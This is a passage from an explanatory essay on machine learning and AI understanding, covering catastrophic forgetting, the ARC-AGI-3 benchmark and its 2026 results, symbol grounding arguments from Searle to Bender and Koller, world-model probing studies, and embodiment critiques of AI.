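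Karpathy's argument doesn't resolve Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn from an ordinary day's work. A zebra keeps learning after its first hour, while the refund agent's weights don't change from Monday to Friday.

### Why networks forget

Developers usually don't keep training a model on each day's work, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that add two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first.

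A network with only two weights shows how this happens. Its output is

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

Suppose a question about a company's old software sets both inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, to 1, and the right output is 2. Training with both weights starting at zero brings each to 1. A question about the new software sets *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to 0, and the right output is 3. Training on this question raises *w*₁ to 3 and doesn't change *w*₂. The network now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

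The network forgot because nothing in the second round of training penalised mistakes about the old software. It had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly. Alternating between the two questions in training would have led it to those weights. Researchers call this remedy replay. It works well, but the developer has to keep suitable old data and use computing power to train on it again. For a model that has learned from trillions of tokens, it is hard to know which old examples to include.

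Another approach is to protect the weights that matter most to old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, adds a charge for moving them:

penalty = error on the new task + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old training, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.5 from its old value adds a penalty of 2 when Fᵢ is 8, but only 0.025 when Fᵢ is 0.1. The network therefore learns mainly by changing weights that the old tasks hardly use. After many tasks, it may have few such weights left. Developers can also freeze the old network and add new parts for each task, but then the system grows and needs a way to select which part to use.

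A 2025 experiment by Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta shows how severe forgetting can be in language models and how much careful design can reduce it. They taught a model new facts, then measured how well it still answered older questions. Ordinary training of all the weights cut its score on the old questions by 89%. Training a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt a model with less computation, cut it by 71%. Lin and colleagues then used a model with a large internal table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any input. They changed only the slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. This model learned as many new facts, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

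In SEAL, a 2025 system built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model reads a passage, writes its own study material and trains on it. Reinforcement learning rewards material that helps the model later answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy was 33.5% when the model trained on the passages alone and 47.0% when it also trained on its own material. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

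In these experiments, fairly small models retained added facts well. That is encouraging, but still far from what the refund agent would need to do, which is to keep learning for months from work that includes its own mistakes and customers' lies, without a researcher to choose what it studies.

Some systems avoid the problem by changing their weights only temporarily. In test-time training, a system practises on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it. This can improve its performance on that puzzle, but if it then discards the changes, it starts the next one with its original weights. The method reached 53.5% on the private version of Chollet's original ARC puzzles in 2024.

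### Learning an unfamiliar game

The third version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well a system learns a task it has not seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing companies' models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

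The score depends on the number of actions. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. For each completed level,

score = (typical person's actions ÷ machine's actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the person. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%, and at 100 actions it would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a machine that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

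To set the human standard, the foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The standard for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a machine that scored 60% on those games would beat the average tester, even though it would appear to fall far short of humans when compared with the 100% figure.

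When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation stopped a model once it had taken five times as many actions as a person, so a model that finished every level within that limit would score at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore finished very few of the games, if any. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

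Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026) reports those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz's November essay "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" gives the figure for Claude Fable 5.2, which Faisal's December article puts slightly higher, at 81.2%.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
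|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### What the adapter changed

The two setups differ in what a model can retain during a game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter setup, as ARC Prize defines it, uses the provider's own tools for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised long conversations to fit the context.

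In July, OpenAI's engineers had noticed that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest part too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

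GPT-6 Astra's results were similar. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extended reasoning switched off, so memory improved its score more than extra reasoning did.

ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard setup gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% better measures whether a model can learn these games efficiently, while its 70.3% also reflects how well it keeps notes.

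An adapter of this kind differs from software that people design specifically for the games. ARC Prize Foundation found that one such program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games without changing any weights. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the higher score. Results like these show what a model can do with expert help, and they partly reflect the intelligence of the experts who designed the software.

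Entrants in the year's competition built more general forms of memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available when its context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor. The model's weights did not change in response to the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the prize for best paper with an agent that keeps its whole history and searches it with code, which is close to the memory Turing described in 1951.

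### What a perfect score does not prove

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn from the current input. With the adapter, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human standard. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and acknowledges that it was wrong. However, the model's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester.

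The score cannot show how much of this ability came from practice on similar games before the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that such practice inflated scores on the two earlier versions. Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' colour code correctly although its instructions didn't mention it. To prevent this, the foundation made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how the system works (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). People who play many video games also learn new ones faster, so such practice would not make the learning fake, but it would make success on these games weaker evidence about learning elsewhere.

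ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated the warning in September. Its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Work for a company is rarely like this, because customers change their minds, colleagues update the software, and the agent may have to ask what its employer wants. GPT-6.2 Astra inferred the unstated goal of every game on the test, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds it poor at working out what the user meant, despite being very good at extremely hard problems.

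ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning only within a single game. A model's notes and reasoning don't carry over to the next game, so a model that retained nothing between games could still score 100%.

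## Whether machines understand what their symbols mean

The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain no words, so a model can master them without connecting any word to anything. Language models do most of their other work in words, and critics have long doubted that a machine can know what its words are about. People who say that a machine does or doesn't "understand" language may have any of three abilities in mind:

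- *Using words correctly*: giving sensible answers and drawing sensible conclusions, such as that an open umbrella will not fit in a drawer.
- *Connecting words to things*: picking out the umbrella in a room when someone asks for it.
- *Having a world model*: having an internal representation that supports predictions about altered situations, such as what would happen in the rain if the umbrella were made of paper.

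Adults usually have all three, but a person or machine can have one without another. A person blind from birth can use the word "red" correctly without being able to pick out red things by sight. A supermarket scanner connects a barcode to a tin of beans but cannot answer a question about beans. A weather program can predict what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer without using any words.

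### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a machine can use words correctly without understanding them is in *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the American philosopher John Searle (1980). His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program can use stored information about restaurants to answer that the man did not eat the hamburger. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to "weak" AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

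Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

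1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's argument as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. Searle did not deny that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He concluded that another machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, and that running a program would not be enough to give it those powers.

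According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also considered the objection that a Chinese-speaking subsystem would then exist in the man's head. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

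Even if the man does not understand, the system might, because a system can lack an ability that something running inside it has. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation will play games that the laptop's own operating system cannot. Searle's example also relies on people's intuitions about a process they cannot picture. A model with 405 billion weights needs about two sums per weight, or 810 billion sums, to produce one token. A man doing one sum a second would take nearly 26,000 years. Still, the systems reply offers only the system's good answers as evidence that it understands, and Searle was right that relying on those answers assumes the point in dispute.

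The *robot reply* proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbol for hamburgers is connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese.

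The concession counts against strong AI as Searle defined it. The rest of his answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. If the robot fetches a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese, its words are connected to things, whatever the man inside it knows. The robot may still lack a conscious grasp of meaning, as Searle could reply, but that would not limit what it can do. His argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so it cannot show that a machine will fall short of human-level performance.

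### The dictionary and the symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the discussion from consciousness to the connection between words and things. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it. Harnad asked how the meaning of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine itself.

Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more symbols you cannot read. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already spoke another language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought that nobody could learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and that a machine with nothing but symbols is in the same position as someone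 trying to do so.

Relations between words narrow down what the words could mean. From text alone, a learner could work out that four words name directions, which pairs are opposites, and what order they follow around the compass. The learner still could not tell which way north was, because the same relations would hold if all four directions were rotated by a quarter-turn. If someone then pointed north, the learner would know all four. Text can therefore narrow the possible meanings considerably, and a little contact with the world may then settle the meanings of many words at once.

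Harnad proposed building meaning from the senses in three stages. A system would first keep copies of what its senses receive, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, so that it could name one. Finally, it could combine names it had already connected to things. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "a striped horse". Harnad suggested neural networks for learning the features, and the models that matched words to pictures using recordings from children's head cameras did roughly this.

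Abstract words are harder to fit into this scheme. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that research on the subject favours sentences about physical actions, such as kicking a ball, although much of what people know has no obvious counterpart in the senses. Harnad's scheme could use simpler words to define a word like "justice", which names nothing anyone can point at, but people who use the word perfectly well disagree about its definition. So not every word can need a connection to the senses, even if a language as a whole needs some.

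### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is about something outside language. Understanding an expression, on their account, is working out the speaker's intent. They concluded that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, because it receives many expressions but no intents.

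Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies, "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what the words refer to and cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

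Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour. Their bear example was not sensitive enough, since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI pretrained on text alone, could give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides, physics textbooks and many accounts of people making things. Those texts describe how sticks behave, so a model can learn facts about sticks without encountering one. But like the octopus, a model that takes in only text still could not tell which was which if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it.

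Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. Developers now also train the leading models on images and sound, and use reinforcement learning to train them to act in software, where the word "delete" is connected to a file that disappears. This gives some of their words the kind of connection Harnad wanted, though it may not work as it does in people. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted experiments on how people mentally simulate what they read, and found that models trained on images and text were sensitive to some features that a description implied but did not state, such as colour.

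### What a network learned from lists of Othello moves

A machine might use words well and connect them to things but still have no world model. Researchers first looked for one in networks small enough to examine closely. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules or shown a board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The moves were legal but chosen at random, so the network had no strategy to copy.

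The network learned to predict legal moves very reliably. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, so a person would need to keep track of the board. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the board from the first network's internal activity, and it identified the state of most squares correctly. They then altered the activity to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows the network was using the information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe was enough if it recorded discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

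*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes such experiments as evidence that language models can function as world models. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by testing how networks apply what they have learned to new tasks. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board. A network that represents the board should treat those sequences alike and distinguish sequences that lead to different boards. A network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

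These networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves, which was still a good deal. In another test by Vafa and colleagues, networks had to identify which player had more discs. A network first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues was about planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very good predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that have nothing to do with planets:

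force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun ÷ distance²

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would learn this law or only something like Kepler's ellipses. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

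They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using a few correct examples. A network that had learned Newton's law would have needed little help, but this one did badly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × mass)), which does not include distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses found Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

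Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that those 10 values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, and many people who learned the law at school would also fail it.

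In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the network's failure partly to how it received positions. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, with a random starting code. Neighbouring positions therefore had unrelated codes at first. Even after training, the network had only a rough map of space, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

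In their own simulations, Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training to make it more robust. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Over a short interval, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × interval²

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it will reach 14 unless a force acts on it. The network can predict the next position from two positions only if it also works out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With many positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The table shows how well simple probes could recover each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

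| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This result gives some support to each side. An ordinary network can come to represent Newton's force without anyone building in the law, so Vafa and colleagues had not found a general limit of such networks. But it did so only when researchers who already knew Newton's law restricted it to two positions. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction alone would favour the ellipses. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which can detect information in a network but can't show that the network would use it in a new task.

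Language models can also represent how something works by writing it as a program, as Zeng and colleagues' agents did with the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such a program is a full world model, since one can change the situation and run it again. The agents had expert help and the games were simple, but their success shows that a system can build a good model of something new even if its weights contain no simple law.

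### Comparing concepts with people's

None of these experiments shows whether machines divide up the world as people do. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,854 everyday objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. On each trial, a model chose the odd one out of three objects. ChatGPT-3.5 used written descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision used photographs, and each made 4.7 million choices. The researchers compared these with 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people who saw photographs.

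They then described every object with 66 numbers that best accounted for the choices. Each number measured one quality, such as how closely the object was related to food or animals. Of ChatGPT's 66 qualities, 31 correlated above 0.4 with one of the human qualities, as did 42 of Gemini's. That threshold is fairly low, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one quality accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. People also used colours such as red and black, which were missing from both models' lists. This could be explained for ChatGPT by its having only written descriptions to work from, but Gemini was given the pictures.

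Du and colleagues also compared these descriptions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. On one measure, ChatGPT's description matched the brain activity about 60% as well as the description based on human choices did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise reports that concepts learned only by predicting text can predict people's judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity.

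The resemblance is weaker for what people sense and do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales with human ratings from earlier studies. Those studies had collected ratings from 829 people for some scales and 3,500 for the rest. The comparison tested whether a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with one another.

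| Type of scale | Example, for the word "flower" | Comparisons in which models matched people | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and general | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues also compared which words each model and each person treated as similar. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreement with people was 1.87 standard deviations lower on the movement scales than on the emotional and general scales, a very large difference, but only 0.13 lower on the sensory scales. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, both gaps exceeded two standard deviations.

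GPT-4 accounted for every match on the sensory and movement scales. OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in the improvement of Google's Gemini over PaLM. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement, but a general improvement would not explain why the gains were concentrated in vision.

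A mismatch on these scales does not show that a model fails to understand a word. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born with little or no sight have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, and they must have acquired these concepts largely through language. A model can also learn from text how exciting people find flowers, so a match does not show that it has the experience.

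People reveal more about their concepts when they list whatever properties a word brings to mind than when they rate the word on a given scale. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such listing experiments on abstract words with 21 language models, including leading ones. The researchers found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they grounded the words, or related them to what people sense, do and feel. But the paper also cites studies in which language models came close to people's ratings of how words relate to emotion, the senses and movement. Inside two Gemma models, the researchers found features related to the senses, inner states and social life. Language models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but to use it differently from people when they list properties.

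### Human-like concepts and accurate ones

On this evidence, language models group objects and judge the emotional tone of words in broadly human ways. Their associations with the senses are less human-like, and their associations with movement even less so, perhaps because they have no body. Most of these measurements come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Training on images has since narrowed some of the gaps, but *The Grounding Gap* shows that a large gap remained in 2026.

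A representation can be human-like without being accurate. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, although it would go straight. A machine with a perfectly human-like representation of physics would make the same mistake, which an engineer would not want. A machine could also predict such paths correctly without knowing what it is like to throw a ball.

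However, making a machine more human-like can sometimes make it more accurate. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its vision models organised images differently from people, for example by missing what a car and an aircraft have in common. Training the models to match people's judgements more closely also made them more robust and better at generalising. Human categories have had to work in many situations, so a system trained for one narrow purpose can benefit from using them.

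Researchers have to test accuracy separately for each subject, preferably in situations unlike those in the training data. A network that fits ellipses to orbits and one that computes forces may make the same predictions for every planet they were trained on. Their predictions would differ if a second star passed close by, and only the network that computes forces would have a principled way to predict how the planets would then move.

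## Bodies, skills and knowledge that cannot be put into words

In his 1948 report, Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body. He imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, using television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing thought would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex, sport or much else that interests people. He called this approach probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical.

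Turing proposed starting with a brain that had little or no body, and at most the means to see, hear and speak. It could work in five fields: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translation, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography suited it well because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages would be the most impressive, since it is the most human of the five, but he thought it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

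Machines have since done well in all five fields, and Turing's doubt about language was largely mistaken. Language models learned to write fluently from text without needing to move, although text alone may not connect their words to what they stand for.

By 1950 Turing was less worried about the machine's lack of a body. He joked that nobody could ask a machine without legs to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and that other children would make fun of it at school. But he thought one need not be too concerned about legs and eyes, and cited Helen Keller's education. Keller learned without sight or hearing, which she lost to illness at 19 months, but her example doesn't show that a pupil can learn without a body, because she could still walk, touch, taste and smell. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller grasped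 that the spelling was a name for what she felt.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Some critics think that a machine without a body would lack one kind of knowledge. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who edited *Mind* when it published Turing's paper, distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he denied that knowing how consists of knowing a set of rules. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require another rule, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

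A computer avoids this regress because its circuits carry out an instruction without needing further instructions. Ryle's argument therefore counts against one picture of skill but does not rule out a skilled machine.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher who was Turing's colleague at Manchester, summed up the matter by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into the fall, and the turn that balances a given lean depends on speed:

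radius of turn = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the angle of lean)

A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second and leaning 10 degrees makes a turn with a radius of 25 ÷ (9.8 × 0.176), or about 14.5 metres. At half the speed and the same lean, the radius is a quarter as large. Cyclists make these turns without having heard of the formula, and memorising it does not stop a beginner from falling off.

The example also shows that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. A physicist can state the rule that the cyclist cannot, so a description of a skill can exist even when a skilled person is unable to give it.

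### Dreyfus on skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A learner driver might follow a rule such as changing gear at 10 miles an hour, which gives the wrong result on a steep hill. An experienced driver responds to the hill, the load and the sound of the engine together. Dreyfus thought that such experts had stopped using rules, whereas many researchers assumed that they were following more complicated rules too quickly to notice them. He also argued that any rule holds only if other things are equal, and that a program would need further rules to decide whether they were.

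Turing had already accepted much of this in 1950. He wrote that no rule book could cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights, since a fault might make red and green appear together. But he distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour, as a machine does. Such laws would also be hard to discover by observation. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one.

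This is a sound reply to anyone who concludes that people cannot be machines. But it does not defend the programs Dreyfus was mainly attacking, which did rely on written rules of conduct. Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. MYCIN's fatal advice about cholera came from applying a rule where other things were not equal, and the neural networks that later succeeded do not rely on written rules.

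Dreyfus was also more cautious than some of his followers. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, he wrote that it was "not in principle impossible" for computers to speak our language, though he doubted that the techniques of the time would come close. Fjelland (2020) revives his argument that computers are not in the world, and concludes that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. For Dreyfus, being in the world meant having a body, needs and a stake in what happens. Language models have acquired a great deal of competence without obviously having any of these, so Fjelland's conclusion needs a separate argument that the abilities they still lack depend on being in the world.

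### Starting from insects

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later replied to Sutton, acted on similar doubts. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, he built robots in layers that each linked sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. No layer needed a detailed internal map. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look at the world again instead of reasoning about a stored description.

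Brooks's main argument came from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. The development of sensing and acting took up nearly all of that time. Brooks inferred that these abilities were the hard part, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a creature could sense and act. He therefore wanted to begin with machines like insects and work up to more intelligent ones.

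Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and walking for so long that people find them easy and fail to notice how difficult they are.

Moravec's view has held up better than Brooks's. Machines proved famous theorems before they could reliably make a bed, so they did not need insect-like skills before they could reason. A rival to Moravec's explanation is that people have written down a vast amount of their reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded what their fingers do while folding a towel. If the shortage of recordings is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more of them.

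Something similar happened with language. The British sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that people regarded mental arithmetic as a peak of intelligence until calculators made fluent conversation look harder. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) wrote that machines could not yet reliably translate into French a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it was too small". The translator has to realise that "it" means the suitcase, which is feminine in French. Current language models do this easily.

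### Denning's argument

The American computer scientist Peter Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, combines tacit knowledge and the body into a case against the whole of Turing's programme. In his view, Turing's mistake was to suppose that intelligence could exist without a body, and therefore in software. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives the main steps, which one can set out as follows:

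1. A computer can work only with data and instructions that somebody or something has encoded in a physical form it can process.
2. Much of what people know is tacit and embodied. Denning lists common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.
3. Tacit knowledge cannot be encoded.
4. Human-level intelligence depends on this knowledge.
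5. Computers therefore cannot reach human-level intelligence.

Premise 1 is true of every digital computer, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Denning supports premise 3 with two examples: Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense, and a violinist who plays beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. Both examples concern people trying to put knowledge into words. Fenstermacher (2005) had already argued in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* that an inability to explain knowledge does not imply that nobody can represent it formally.

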